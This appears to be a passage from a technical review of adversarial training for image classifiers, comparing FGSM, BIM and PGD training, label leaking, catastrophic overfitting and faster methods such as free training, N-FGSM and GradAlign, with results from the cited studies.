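The FGSM-trained network failed on every image under PGD, although tests with FGSM alone would suggest that the training had solved the problem. It was no more robust to PGD than the ordinary network, and its accuracy on unaltered images was almost five percentage points lower. It also scored 0.0% on PGD examples that Mądry and colleagues generated using an independently trained copy, so an attacker wouldn't have needed access to its parameters.

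Training against PGD gave far better results. The network's accuracy fell by about eight points on unaltered images, but it was still 45.8% under the 20-step attack, which used almost three times as many steps as the attack in training. Accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps of a first-order attack with a different loss, based on the gap between the scores for the correct label and the best wrong one. The conjecture predicts this, but the network still misclassified more than half of the images under attack, and Mądry and colleagues called its robustness "far from satisfactory".

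FGSM can still be a reasonable attack to train against when the perturbation budget ε is small. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss is then often close enough to linear that FGSM produces nearly the same examples as PGD.

### Label leaking

The 95.1% in the FGSM row is suspicious even without the PGD results, because it is higher than the 90.3% on unaltered images, which means the attack made the images easier for the network to classify. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a network's true robust accuracy cannot exceed its ordinary accuracy.

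Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same effect on ImageNet and named it label leaking. A network they trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered images, but 88.7% of FGSM images whose pixel values were changed by up to 8 levels. FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, so the pattern of raised and lowered pixels carries information about that label. A network that trains on these images can learn to infer the label from the pattern, which is easier than recognising what the picture shows. FGSM test images also carry this information, so the network can classify them the same way.

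Their experiments fit this explanation. The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with the attack that moves towards the least likely label, which does not use the correct label. The network trained this way scored 77.3% on unaltered images and 73.4% under attack. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise. PGD uses the correct label, but its random starts and repeated steps leave no such simple pattern for the network to learn.

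Kurakin and colleagues recommended against testing robustness with FGSM or other one-step attacks that use the correct label, because these attacks can leak the label to the model. Leaks can occur even when accuracy on adversarial images stays below accuracy on clean images. In the MNIST network from the original FGSM paper, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, too few to have been noticed at the time.

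### Networks too small to learn from PGD

PGD training also needs a large enough network. Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network that had two filters (small pattern detectors) in its first layer and four in its second, then repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks learned nothing useful from PGD training and gave every image the same label.

The training objective helps explain this outcome. A network that ignores its input and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30, and no perturbation can change that. A network that gives the correct digit a probability of 99% on unaltered images but only 1% under attack is far more useful, but its loss on the adversarial examples is 4.61. If a small network cannot represent anything both accurate and robust, training will push it toward the useless uniform prediction because that has the lower adversarial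 loss.

Not every smaller network failed this way. On CIFAR-10, a network one-tenth as wide reached 79.4% accuracy on unaltered images after PGD training, and 43.7% under 20 steps of PGD. Making the network ten times wider added about eight points on unaltered images and two under PGD.

Capacity may also explain part of the disagreement with Kurakin and colleagues, who had suspected that their networks were too small for multi-step training. But the set-ups also differed in other ways. Kurakin used ImageNet, which has more labels (1,000) and larger images than Mądry's datasets. Kurakin's usual batches were half unaltered images, and adversarial images carried about 23% of the weight in the loss, whereas Mądry's networks trained on adversarial images alone. No experiment in either paper separates these causes.

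Computation was an obstacle too. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports the first PGD training on ImageNet, which used 53 machines, each with one graphics processor.

### Testing the conjecture on the published models

Mądry and colleagues released their networks and invited other researchers to attack them. According to the *mnist challenge* page, they published the parameters of the MNIST network in October 2017, opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks the following month and stopped taking entries in May 2022. The leaderboard is a cleaner test than most comparisons between attacks because every entrant attacked the same network with the same budget, so a lower robust accuracy could come only from a better attack.

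Many of the later attacks were still first-order. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) lists improvements to PGD that choose better starting points, target several labels or replace the cross-entropy loss. The conjecture covers all of these because they use only gradients.

Ordinary PGD looks for a change to the image that makes the correct label less likely, whichever wrong label replaces it. A run may therefore use up its steps moving towards one wrong label when it could have reached another. Multi-targeted PGD runs a separate attack towards each wrong label and keeps the best result. This takes nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet, before any restarts.

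The multi-targeted attack's objective can also match the definition of an error more closely than cross-entropy does. If z_y is the network's score for the correct label and z_j is its score for a wrong label j, the network misclassifies the image when z_j − z_y is above zero for at least one j. Cevher shows that an attacker who could maximise this difference exactly for every wrong label, and then take the largest, would find an error whenever one exists. Maximising cross-entropy exactly does not guarantee this. PGD can only approximate the maximum in either case.

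In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) attacked the published CIFAR-10 network with several versions of PGD, using a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. Their own version, also called WITCHcraft, draws a new random step size for each colour value at every step to avoid getting stuck in a cycle.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 47.04% |
| WITCHcraft, 20 steps | 45.92% |
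| PGD, 100 steps | 45.29% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | 45.21% |
| WITCHcraft, 100 steps | 45.20% |

The random step sizes lowered robust accuracy by 1.12 points at 20 steps but by only 0.09 at 100, or nine images out of 10,000. More steps or restarts would therefore have given ordinary PGD most of the improvement over a short run. Chiang and colleagues described multi-targeted PGD as the best white-box attack yet reported on this network, though it needed much more computation than earlier methods.

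The MNIST leaderboard covers a longer period. In their paper, Mądry and colleagues had brought the network down to 89.3% with their strongest attack, 20 runs of PGD. A copy of the leaderboard at Ecosyste.ms gives 88.36% for multi-targeted PGD in August 2019 and 88.13% for PGD with an improved starting point in February 2020. The lowest figure, from August 2021, is 88.00%. Almost four years of public competition had found adversarial examples for roughly another 130 of the 10,000 test images. (The comparison is approximate, because the challenge used more than one trained copy of the network.)

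Square Attack, one of the successful MNIST entries, used no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. In January 2020 it reached 88.25%, slightly better than multi-targeted PGD. The network's first layer may have helped it. Mądry and colleagues found that this layer mostly compares each pixel with a few thresholds and ignores any value below them. For a pixel below all of the thresholds, the gradient is zero, even if a larger permitted change would cross one and affect the result. Random search can find such a change, but an attack that only follows gradients has no information about it.

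The claim that PGD is the strongest first-order attack was not literally true even for these networks, since multi-targeted PGD is also a first-order attack and finds more errors. But it was a good approximation, because better attacks lowered the scores by only a point or two once PGD had enough steps and restarts. A single 20-step run was less reliable, as running the same attack with more computation lowered the CIFAR-10 score by almost two points.

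This evidence covers only two kinds of network on two small datasets, and both had been trained against PGD, where the conjecture is most likely to hold. PGD did far worse on another adversarially trained MNIST model, and it fails almost completely on some other kinds of defence. Mądry and colleagues supported their conjecture with experiments, but no later theorem has proved it. The results of training on PGD were a stronger argument for using it. At the same budget, a 20-step attack reduced the FGSM-trained network's accuracy to zero, while the PGD-trained network kept more than half of its accuracy.

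## What studies found when they compared attacks for training

Mądry and colleagues showed that training on PGD examples can produce a far more robust network than training on FGSM examples, but they did not train a network on BIM examples. The claims that PGD is the most suitable attack for training and that BIM is highly efficient are based on later comparisons of many attacks. Several of these comparisons measured how quickly and how often each attack fools an ordinary model, which doesn't show how robust a model becomes after training on that attack's examples.

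### Speed and error rates on undefended models

*Adversarial Training Methods for Deep Learning* (Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud, 2022) reviewed 78 papers from 2016 to 2021, selected from 238 search results. It sorted the training methods mainly by the attack that generates the examples, and discussed PGD and BIM under a single heading. The review concluded that research on adversarial training concentrates on FGSM and PGD examples, but this doesn't show that training on them produces the most robust models.

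Brunner, Reif and Rejzek (2024) summarize the review's ratings of individual attacks in *Improving Resilience And Robustness In Artificial Intelligence Systems Through Adversarial Training*. They describe an attack as suitable for training if it needs little computation and fools the model at least moderately often. Slow attacks with high success rates are suitable only for testing a finished model. By these ratings, FGSM, BIM and PGD are all suitable for training. BIM and PGD succeed slightly more often than FGSM, and BIM is no more efficient than PGD.

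For their own comparison, Brunner and colleagues adapted three large networks, already trained to classify photographs, to CIFAR-10, traffic signs and pictures of skin lesions. For MNIST they trained three small networks from scratch. They ran each attack on 250 images that the network had classified correctly, and recorded the share that the network then misclassified and the average time per image. The table gives averages over the three networks for two of the datasets, using the ℓ∞ version of each attack where one exists.

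| Attack | Errors, MNIST | Seconds per image, MNIST | Errors, CIFAR-10 | Seconds per image, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65.7% | 0.01 | 69.0% | 0.42 |
| BIM | 96.0% | 0.38 | 99.7% | 3.95 |
| PGD | 97.7% | 0.18 | 99.7% | 4.18 |
| Auto-PGD | 99.7% | 0.26 | 99.0% | 6.40 |
| DeepFool | 98.0% | 0.14 | 100% | 3.51 |

Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. DeepFool repeatedly moves an image towards the nearest wrong label, looking for the smallest change that causes an error.

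BIM and PGD caused the same number of errors on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST they differed by about four images out of 250. Both attacks fooled the model on nearly every image, so these results can't show which would find more errors on a more robust model.

The times also show no consistent difference between the two attacks. BIM was about 5% faster than PGD on CIFAR-10 but took twice as long on MNIST. Equal settings should give nearly equal times, so the twofold gap suggests different settings or different software. Brunner and colleagues don't report the budgets or the numbers of steps. They describe BIM as an attack without a norm, although its clipping imposes an ℓ∞ limit. They also observed that BIM blurred images where PGD added noise, which would be odd if both attacks had run with the same settings.

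DeepFool was faster than both attacks and caused at least as many errors. Brunner and colleagues still did not recommend it, because it had degraded some images beyond recognition. Such images count as successes in the error rate unless the evaluator limits how much an attack may change an image.

The larger problem is that the definition of a suitable attack, one that is quick and moderately successful, doesn't measure how robust a network becomes when trained on it. FGSM easily meets that definition, since it took about a tenth as long as PGD on CIFAR-10 and fooled the networks on more than two-thirds of the images. But Mądry's FGSM-trained network lost all its accuracy under PGD.

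Other comparisons share this limitation. Bezirganyan and Sergoyan, in *A Brief Comparison Between White Box, Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, tested four attacks only on fixed models, comparing how often they caused an error, how often they produced the intended wrong label, how long they took and how visible the changes were.

### Models trained on each attack

A direct comparison would train one copy of a model on each attack and then test every copy on every attack. Galib and Bashyal, whose ranking of attacks on time series appeared earlier, did the first part. They trained separate models on FGSM, BIM and PGD examples, with five steps for BIM and PGD and budgets between 0.1 and 0.3. However, they tested each model only on the attack it had trained on, so their results don't show how well it resists the other attacks.

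One of their six tasks was to tell from a recording of brain activity whether a person's eyes were open. The table shows accuracy on this task, averaged over their seven types of network. A dash means they give no result for that combination.

| Training examples | FGSM test | BIM test | PGD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 60.9% | 73.0% | 62.3% |
| FGSM | 78.1% | – | – |
| BIM | – | 78.3% | – |
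| PGD | – | – | 66.6% |

The numbers in each column come from the same test, so they can be used to rank the models. Each row shows one model's accuracy against attacks that were and were not used in its training. If all the attacks use the same budget, the lowest number in the row is the best available estimate of the model's robust accuracy, because every number in the row is an upper bound on it.

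Along the diagonal, each model is tested on the attack it was trained on, so both the model and the test change. The PGD-trained models have the lowest score here, which might mean that PGD is a poor attack to train on or that it is harder to withstand. On their own test, the FGSM-trained models gained about 17 points over ordinary training, compared with four for the PGD-trained models, but we can't tell whether that matters without the missing cells. The diagonal alone would also have favoured Mądry's FGSM-trained network, which scored zero under PGD.

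Galib and Bashyal concluded that PGD is the hardest of the three attacks to recover from, and suggested that its random starts are the reason. If recovery is measured by the error that remains after training, their figures support that ranking on only two of the six datasets. On temperature, humidity and wind speed, the BIM-trained models had the largest remaining error. They favoured FGSM over both other attacks for efficiency, as expected, since it takes one step and the others take five.

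Their method also differs from adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues defined it. They describe adding a perturbed copy of the training data to the original data, then testing the new model on the perturbed test data they already had. If they made those test examples against the undefended model, as their description suggests, the scores measure whether the same examples also fool the new model. An attacker who computed gradients on the new model might fool it much more often.

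*Adversarial Attack and Defence through Adversarial Training and Feature Fusion* trained a network to recognise diabetic eye disease on a dataset that was half original pictures and half FGSM pictures made in advance. It then used similar datasets made with DeepFool and with speckle noise, and a final one that combined them all. The network trained on the combined set was more robust than the one trained on the FGSM set, which the paper attributes to the additional data. Since the amount of data and the mixture of attacks changed together, the comparison gives little evidence about any one attack. The attack pictures were also fixed, so they did not adapt to the network as it learned.

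In *Evaluation of Adversarial Training on Different Types of Neural Networks*, Abou Khamis and Matrawy (2020) trained 30 models to detect attacks on computer networks, generating new adversarial examples for every batch. The models covered three types of neural network, two datasets of network traffic and five attacks: FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for a small perturbation by optimisation. BIM and PGD did similar damage to most of the undefended models, although PGD did more damage to one.

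Adversarial training improved accuracy in almost every case, though some of the models trained on C&W or DeepFool examples scored lower than the rest. But these scores again come from testing each model against the attack used to train it, so C&W and DeepFool may simply have been harder tests. The models were also unusually simple. They used only five input features for each connection, which gives an attack far fewer directions in which to perturb the input than the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

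*Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size* provides better evidence on FGSM and PGD. It includes results for an 18-layer image network trained with one attack and tested against the other. The FGSM used in this training adds a random start, one of several changes meant to make single-step training workable.

| Training attack | Unaltered images | FGSM test | PGD test, 10 steps |
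|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 82.33% | 51.52% | 45.96% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 80.22% | 52.23% | 49.12% |

The PGD-trained network did better against both attacks, so its lead does not depend on facing the attack it was trained on. Testing with FGSM alone would have shown a lead of only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 3.2 under PGD. PGD training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about two points.

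In the PGD row, accuracy fell from 49.12% under 10 steps of PGD to 48.55% under 50 steps, 47.81% under C&W and 45.61% under AutoAttack, a standard test that combines four attacks. Testing the model only on the attack used to train it would therefore overestimate its robust accuracy by at least 3.5 points.

PGD training also beat FGSM training outside image classification. *ADS Guard*, a 2026 study of systems that infer from sensor readings whether a room is occupied, trained several kinds of network both ways. It found PGD training consistently better but published figures only for that version. It used budgets of 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the dataset.

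None of these studies trained one model on BIM and another on PGD and then tested both models on both attacks. Their results support PGD over FGSM for training, but don't show whether PGD is better than BIM. With equal settings, PGD and BIM differ only in their starting point, so a large difference between the trained models would be surprising.

### A grid of norms

The norm of the training attack can matter as much as the choice of attack. Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2024), in *Not So Robust after All*, tested two 50-layer CIFAR-10 networks, one trained on PGD with an ℓ2 budget and the other with an ℓ∞ budget.

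| Norm in training | Unaltered images | ℓ2 PGD, ε = 0.5, 100 steps | ℓ∞ PGD, ε = 0.025, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 91% | 75% | 54% |
| ℓ∞ | 87% | 66.3% | 68.3% |

Each network beat the other by nine to fourteen points in the column that matches its training. But when Garaev and colleagues trained smaller networks themselves, using five steps of PGD, the ℓ2 version did better against both kinds of attack.

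Garaev and colleagues concluded that ℓ∞ perturbations are much harder to resist than ℓ2 ones, but the budgets they compared allow ℓ∞ perturbations to be larger in ℓ2 length. An ℓ∞ perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by 0.025 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.39, almost three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. After measuring successful perturbations, Garaev and colleagues questioned whether the usual budgets for the two norms are comparable.

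DeepFool and PGD gave very different results on the same networks. At a listed budget of 0.25, the ℓ2-trained network had 12.7% accuracy under DeepFool and 82% under 1,000 steps of PGD. The more likely explanation seems to be that DeepFool exceeded the budget, because its basic form looks for the nearest misclassified input without limiting the distance, but PGD might instead have missed many adversarial examples. The two accuracies can't be compared until an evaluator checks the size of each perturbation.

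### Whether stronger examples train better models

The usual argument for training on a strong attack is that the model can only learn to resist the examples it sees. *Evaluation of GAN-Based Model for Adversarial Training* says that robustness after training depends on whether the attack can find the worst-case examples, so researchers recommend multi-step attacks despite the extra computation. The FGSM failures support this argument, but they don't show that a stronger attack is always better.

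*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) varied the attack's strength by training networks with budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 levels, then tested them all at 8. The network trained at 4 was the most robust, although the test allowed changes twice as large as those used in its training. Training at 1 or 12 gave worse results.

The best of these networks kept 61.4% accuracy against 1,000 steps of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, and 59.3% when the attack used the gap between the scores of the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label. These figures are upper bounds on the network's robust accuracy, and the two attacks are similar enough that they could share a weakness. The training method perturbed the labels as well as the images, so it is harder to tell whether a budget of 4 would be best in ordinary PGD training.

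Another way to vary the strength is to change how completely the attack solves the inner maximisation. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced a measure of this. For an ℓ∞ budget ε, an original image x and a current version xₜ with gradient g, it is:

c(xₜ) = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨xₜ − x, g⟩

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, and the angle brackets denote the dot product of the current perturbation and the gradient. The first term is the largest increase in loss possible within the budget if the loss were linear with this gradient. The second is how much of that increase the current perturbation already achieves. The measure is zero when no small permitted change would raise the loss to first order.

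In the two-variable example from earlier, with a budget of 0.3, the gradient at the original input is (1, 0.6), so the measure is 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48. At BIM's final point, (0.3, −0.3), the gradient is (2.2, −0.6), so both terms equal 0.84 and the measure is zero. It is also zero at the corner where PGD stopped, although the loss there is only half as high. A low value therefore means that the attack has converged, but not necessarily to the highest loss within the budget.

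Wang, Ma and colleagues found that well-converged adversarial examples matter most late in training. Early on, they add little and can reduce the final model's robustness. Their training method starts with a loose target for the convergence measure and lowers it towards zero, so PGD stops early at first and runs closer to convergence later.

Friendly adversarial training, the method from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), follows a similar schedule with a simpler rule. Finding the mildest perturbation that causes an error would take a lot of computation, so the method runs PGD and stops it soon after the model first gives a wrong answer. It allows a small number of further steps at the start of training and more later.

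Suppose PGD may take up to ten steps and the model first misclassifies the image after three. If the rule allows no further steps, training uses the image from step three, which is just across the boundary between two labels; if it allows two more, training uses the image from step five. PGD still takes all ten steps on an image that the model never misclassifies. The rule saves computation on the images that are easiest to attack, and avoids pushing them deep into another class's region before the model has learned to separate the classes.

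Training on milder adversarial examples can keep the task learnable. This fits with the failure of Mądry's smallest networks, which trained on full-strength PGD from the start. The main reported benefit of friendly adversarial training, which uses milder examples, is better accuracy on unaltered images while robustness stays competitive.

Both methods keep PGD's steps but change when the attack stops, so the evidence for them is compatible with PGD being a good choice for training. The evidence does count against the assumption that the best attack for training is the one that reaches the highest loss on every batch.

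### Loss, data and model size

The loss that the attack maximises is also a choice. TRADES, introduced by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separates accuracy on the original image from stability under attack:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities the model assigns to the labels, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one such list differs from another. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises the model if a permitted perturbation changes its answer, whether or not the answer was right. A larger β gives the second term more weight.

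Suppose a two-label model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The first term is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and the divergence is about 0.23. With β = 6, the total is about 1.46, almost all of it from the change in the prediction. Ordinary PGD training would use only the attacked image, and the loss would be −ln 0.6, or about 0.51.

TRADES still uses PGD steps for its inner maximisation, and it needs PGD's random start. BIM starts at the original image, where the divergence compares f(x) with itself. The divergence there is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and BIM would never move. Adding even a little random noise before the first step avoids this problem.

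Changing the loss had a small effect on the 18-layer network described above. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.94% after TRADES training and 45.61% after ordinary training with 10-step PGD. On unaltered images, its accuracy was 80.71% and 80.22%. Training took 111 minutes with TRADES and 103 with PGD. The 0.33-point gain under AutoAttack could easily come from chance differences between training runs, so this comparison is weak evidence for preferring either loss.

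Researchers can adjust many parts of training besides the attack. *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, groups the methods into data enhancement, network design and training configurations, such as the learning rate schedule. Network design had already appeared to matter in Mądry's results, where the wider CIFAR-10 network did better both with and without an attack.

Much larger gains came from combining bigger networks with more data. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, tests its CIFAR-10 entries with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, published by Wang, Pang and colleagues in 2023, described a model that ranked first with about 70% accuracy under that test. They trained a very large network with TRADES on the original photographs and 50 million images made by a generative model. The inner attack was still PGD,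 with ten steps.

Mądry's network, trained with a seven-step attack, kept 45.8% accuracy under a weaker test. The later model was trained with three more steps and scored more than 20 points higher, but it also used a different loss, network and amount of data, so the extra steps alone are unlikely to explain the gap. Comparing the two models can't show how much each change contributed, but the later researchers got their improvement without a much stronger training attack.

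## Training with cheaper attacks, and how it fails

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into running the attack on every batch. Several methods that need less computation train networks almost as robust as those trained with PGD. Some of these methods also fail suddenly partway through training, and testing the network with the attack used in training does not reveal the failure.

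### Counting the passes

Training compute can be measured in units of one forward and one backward pass through the network on a batch of images. Ordinary training takes one unit per parameter update. PGD-k takes k units for the attack and one more for the update, so PGD-7 takes eight times as much compute as ordinary training and PGD-10 takes eleven times as much. Single-step training with FGSM takes twice as much.

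Measured times agree well with this count. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that an epoch (one pass through the training data) on CIFAR-10 took 105 seconds with PGD-7, 25 seconds with FGSM and 13 seconds with a method that needs only one unit per update.

Total training time also depends on the number of epochs. On one GPU, Mądry's published training code would have taken Wong and colleagues about 83 hours for 205 epochs. They used a smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which let them stop after 40 epochs. PGD-7 training then took 69 minutes. This speedup, a factor of about 70, was the largest in their paper and required no change to the attack.

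### Reusing gradients

A backward pass through the network can give the gradient for the parameters and the gradient for the input image at the same time. Ordinary PGD training wastes this, since it uses each pass for one purpose only. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, uses both gradients:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the perturbed batch.
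2. Update the parameters with one gradient.
3. Move the perturbation by a full step of ε with the other, and clip it to the budget.
4. Repeat on the same batch, m times in all, before going on to the next.

The next batch starts from the perturbation left over from the previous one. To keep the total number of updates the same, the method divides the number of epochs by m. With m = 8, the network trains on each image eight times in a row but returns to it an eighth as often.

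On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, free training with m = 8 took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD-7. Its robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 46.8%, slightly higher than the 45.8% of Mądry's PGD-trained network. With fewer repeats the network was much less robust, reaching only 33.9% at m = 2. Free training also made adversarial training on ImageNet practical for a small laboratory. Shafahi and colleagues trained a robust ImageNet model in two days on one workstation with four graphics processors, while two earlier projects had used 53 and 128 processors.

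Free training has since fallen behind PGD training. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has stayed near 46%, including the 46.13% that *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports for a wider network, while better-tuned PGD training has reached about 50%. Researchers still use free training to get robust models with less compute, as in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

### One step from a random start

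Wong and colleagues doubted that a perturbation made for one batch was a useful starting point for different images. They suspected that free training worked mainly because its attack started somewhere other than the original image, so they tried a simple attack that does the same. It draws a random perturbation within the budget, takes one FGSM step of size α from there, and clips the result to the budget.

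The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a budget of 8/255. All the networks have the same design, use the faster training settings, and are tested against 50-step PGD with 10 restarts.

| Training attack | Unaltered images | PGD test | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
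| FGSM from a random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Adding a random start turned FGSM training from a useless method into a reasonable one without slowing it down. Wong and colleagues' claim that it is as effective as PGD training holds only in comparison with Mądry's original result of 45.8% robust accuracy. In their own experiments, the PGD-7 network was 4.6 percentage points more robust than the best FGSM network.

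The speed advantage of FGSM training over PGD-7 also shrinks when the goal is a fixed level of robustness. FGSM took 15 epochs and 6.3 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy, while PGD-7 took 10 epochs and 17.5 minutes. FGSM was therefore 2.8 times as fast, rather than the four times expected from the number of passes alone.

Since FGSM is a weak attack, networks trained with it might still have adversarial examples that PGD misses. Wong and colleagues checked this on MNIST with the exact method that Tjeng and colleagues used, on networks small enough for a solver. At a budget of 0.1, they proved 96.8% robust accuracy for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. The check was too slow at 0.3, the budget used in training, so the evidence there is again only PGD's upper bound on robust accuracy (88.8% and 89.9%, respectively).

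### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during single-step training. Mądry's FGSM-trained network also lacked this robustness at the end of training, but a test at that point doesn't show how the failure developed.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed an 18-layer network through FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For more than 20 epochs the training worked. The average loss that PGD found was never more than 5% above the loss that FGSM found, so the single step was solving the inner maximisation almost as well as PGD. Then, around epoch 23:

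| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Someone watching only the training attack would see accuracy double and might take it for a breakthrough.

Gradient alignment, the last row, measures how close the loss is to linear within the budget. It is the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at the original image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear, because the gradient is then the same everywhere, and 0 if the two gradients are at right angles. In the two-variable example from earlier, the gradient is (1, 0.6) at the original input and (0.2, −0.2) after both values rise by 0.2, which gives a cosine of about 0.24.

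FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is linear, and training doesn't directly penalize nonlinearity. The network can lower its training loss by becoming robust, or by making the loss curve so that it is low where the single step lands. Suppose the loss is 0.2 at the original image, rises to 3 halfway along the FGSM direction and falls to 0.1 at the end. FGSM uses only the end point, where the loss is 0.1, so the update has almost nothing to correct. PGD with smaller steps would stop near the peak. Consistent with this, Wong and colleagues observed that PGD's perturbations for a collapsed network tend to lie further inside the budget, whereas those for a robust network lie mostly at the edge of the budget.

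Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which amplifies fine-grained noise. A tiny random change to the image then switched on many of the network's ReLU units, which changed the gradient. When they set that filter to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such a filter in deep networks, so the details there remain unclear.

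### Why larger budgets make it likelier

FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss. For a smooth loss, the leading error in this approximation grows with the square of the perturbation's length, so doubling ε makes it about four times as large. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255. Adding a random start extended this to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255.

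They argued that the random start helps simply because it shortens the perturbation. After clipping, the typical (root-mean-square) change to each colour value is:

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With ε = 8 levels and α = 10, FGSM with a random start changes each pixel by about 7.1 levels (root mean square), compared with 8 for plain FGSM. With α = 16 the change is exactly 8, because a step that long always ends at the edge of the budget, and that step size gave 0.00% robust accuracy in Wong's table. If the size of the change is what matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7 levels should do as well as FGSM with a random start. When both runs were stopped before any collapse, plain FGSM reached 45.35% robust accuracy and the random start reached 45.60%.

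Another explanation, from Wong and colleagues, was that a random start exposes the network to more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD-10 examples altered so that every colour value changed by the full amount the budget allows, which removes variety in the size of the changes. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, the same as with ordinary PGD-10.

The length explanation is incomplete too, because a later method avoids the collapse with much longer perturbations.

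### More noise without clipping

*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that, because of clipping, the random start can use up budget that the attack step needs. Suppose the budget is 8 levels, the random start raises a pixel value by 6 and the FGSM step raises it by another 8. Clipping cuts the total from 14 to 8, so the step adds only 2 levels and most of the perturbation is random noise.

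N-FGSM treats the noise as a change to the training data instead of part of the attack. It adds uniform noise of up to 2ε to the image, takes a full FGSM step of ε from the noisy image and doesn't clip the result to the budget. A colour value can therefore move by up to 3ε, or 24 levels for a budget of 8. If the noise and the step are independent, the typical change is about 12 levels, compared with 8 for plain FGSM. Despite these larger changes, training did not collapse at any budget up to 24/255.

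Without the noise, de Jorge and colleagues got zero robust accuracy, even with larger steps. They suggest that strong noise keeps the loss smooth around each image, but don't have a full explanation. A slightly larger step can also make training fail. With noise of up to ε, robust accuracy was 49.7% with a step of 1.25ε and zero with a step of 1.5ε.

### Penalising a bent loss

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attacked the problem more directly. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

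λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η)))

Here η is random noise within the budget and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty discourages curvature in the loss. But it depends on gradients, so each update has to differentiate through a gradient computation, which makes training about three times as slow as with plain FGSM.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results against PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, averaged over five runs. The cost column compares each method with 30 epochs of ordinary training, based on the number of passes for every method except GradAlign, for which it uses the measured slowdown. Free training ran for 96 epochs because it needed that many to be competitive.

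| Training method | Cost | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start | 2 | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Free, m = 8 | 3.2 | 45.90% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 6 | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, two-step PGD (PGD-2) did about as well as GradAlign with half the computation. The tests used 1,000 images, so differences of a point or less mean little. GradAlign was worth the extra computation only at 16/255, where PGD-2 collapsed in only some runs.

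N-FGSM matches GradAlign's robustness with the same compute as plain FGSM. When de Jorge and colleagues trained both at 8/255, robust accuracy was 48.12% for N-FGSM and 48.14% for GradAlign. The two were also level under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 16/255. Both are less robust than PGD-10 training, and the gap grows with the perturbation budget. GradAlign trails by 2.5 points at 8/255 and 4.4 at 16/255.

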